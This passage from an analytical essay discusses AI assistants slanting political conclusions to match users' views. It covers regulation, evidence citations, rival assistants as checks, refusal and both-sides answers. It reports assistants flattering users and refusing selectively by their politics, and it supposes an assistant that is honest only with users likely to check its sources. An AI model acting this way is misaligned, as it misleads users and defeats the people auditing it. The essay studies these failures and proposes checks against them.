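Governments have also made rules about AI and politics, but these tend to address the content of answers rather than whether it varies by user. Timoneda notes that China's interim measures on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity. The European Union's AI Act imposes transparency and systemic-risk duties on general-purpose models, but these don't concern political content. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 barred "woke"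 AI from federal contracts and demanded "ideological neutrality", according to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. A system that tailors its answers can look neutral on average, so an agency would have to test it with different users.

A legal ban on tailored conclusions would be easier to enforce than a legal duty to report honestly, because a regulator wouldn't need to know the source's private evidence. It would only need to compare enough answers given to users with different politics who asked the same question. The ban would be hard to write, because it would have to allow a simpler explanation for a schoolchild or a local example for a nurse. A workable rule might forbid only differences in what the answers lead people to conclude, but a court would then have to decide when a difference in emphasis leads people to different conclusions.

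### Checks by users and rivals

Companies can make answers easier to check by linking to evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return citations (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). A similar index for disputed political facts would be most useful if every user who asked about a claim got the same list of evidence, however the assistant worded its answer. A user could then see what her answer had left out, and people who disagreed would have some evidence in common. A list tailored to each user would protect her less, because an assistant can select sources as easily as facts.

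Links provide feedback only if people open them. If one claim in ten is settled without the user opening a source, and an opened source settles the claim half the time, the user would have to open the source for about 40 percent of her answers to keep the assistant honest with her. An assistant that could predict who opens links might be honest only with those people. Independent checks that reach the whole public avoid this problem.

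A rival assistant, like the competing outlets in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, is a good check only if it is independent, which here means that it uses different evidence and has less information about the user. A user can make the check more independent by phrasing her question neutrally and not logging in to the rival assistant. If she pastes in the first answer and says she agrees with it, the rival assistant has the same incentive to flatter her.

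### Refusing, or giving both sides

Refusing political questions prevents an assistant from slanting its answers, but it also stops users from learning anything from it on those questions. In the running example, a user who correctly allows for slant is worse off with refusals than with tailored answers, which still raise her expected accuracy from 70 to 82 percent.

A user who trusts everything she reads loses nothing when a normal source refuses to answer, because without feedback the source would only have repeated her own view. Refusal would also spare her some false confidence. A company that doesn't know whether a user is this trusting can't tell whether refusing would help her.

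OpenAI has moved away from refusal. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec states that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda", as quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. A refusal favours whatever the user already believed. Refusing prevents tailoring only if the system refuses everyone, and in the audits refusals often depended on the user's politics.

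An answer that gives both sides keeps more of the information, especially if it also tells the user how strong each side's evidence is. On a question of values, such as how much to tax the rich, the assistant can set out only the considerations. But if a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, two paragraphs of equal length for and against would mislead her, even if every other user got the same answer. The training by Phan and colleagues reduces the reward for avoiding a position in this way, but it can't determine which questions have an answer.

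### Objections to one answer for everyone

The argument for giving every user the same conclusions is that it restores the pressure a mixed audience puts on a newspaper, and gives people the same text to argue about and correct. One objection is that somebody has to decide what everyone will be told. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the position that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everybody. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their judgements of model behaviour with rankings based on its *Model Spec*. The judgements and rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time, but OpenAI found that the disagreements clustered around subjects such as political content and criticism of conspiracy theories. A company that imposed one style of political answer would therefore be imposing it where its users agree least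 about what a good answer is.

A common answer also spreads its mistakes to everyone. In the running example, a normal source that reports honestly is wrong 20 percent of the time, and both camps then hear the same falsehood. Opposite answers would have given one camp the truth, but that is a weak argument for tailoring, because neither camp would know whether it had heard the truth, and outsiders can find a mistake more easily in a common answer. The risk of shared mistakes is a stronger objection when the people who control the answer don't want anyone to correct it. China's rules could make political answers more uniform, but the government would choose the position.

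These objections apply mainly to questions of value, and to systems with little competition. They don't justify telling two people different things about whether a policy reduced crime. Even on questions of value, each company could give all its users the same answer while differing from its rivals, as newspapers do with their editorials. Users could then choose between positions that anyone can read, and a user who wanted a one-sided case could still ask for it.
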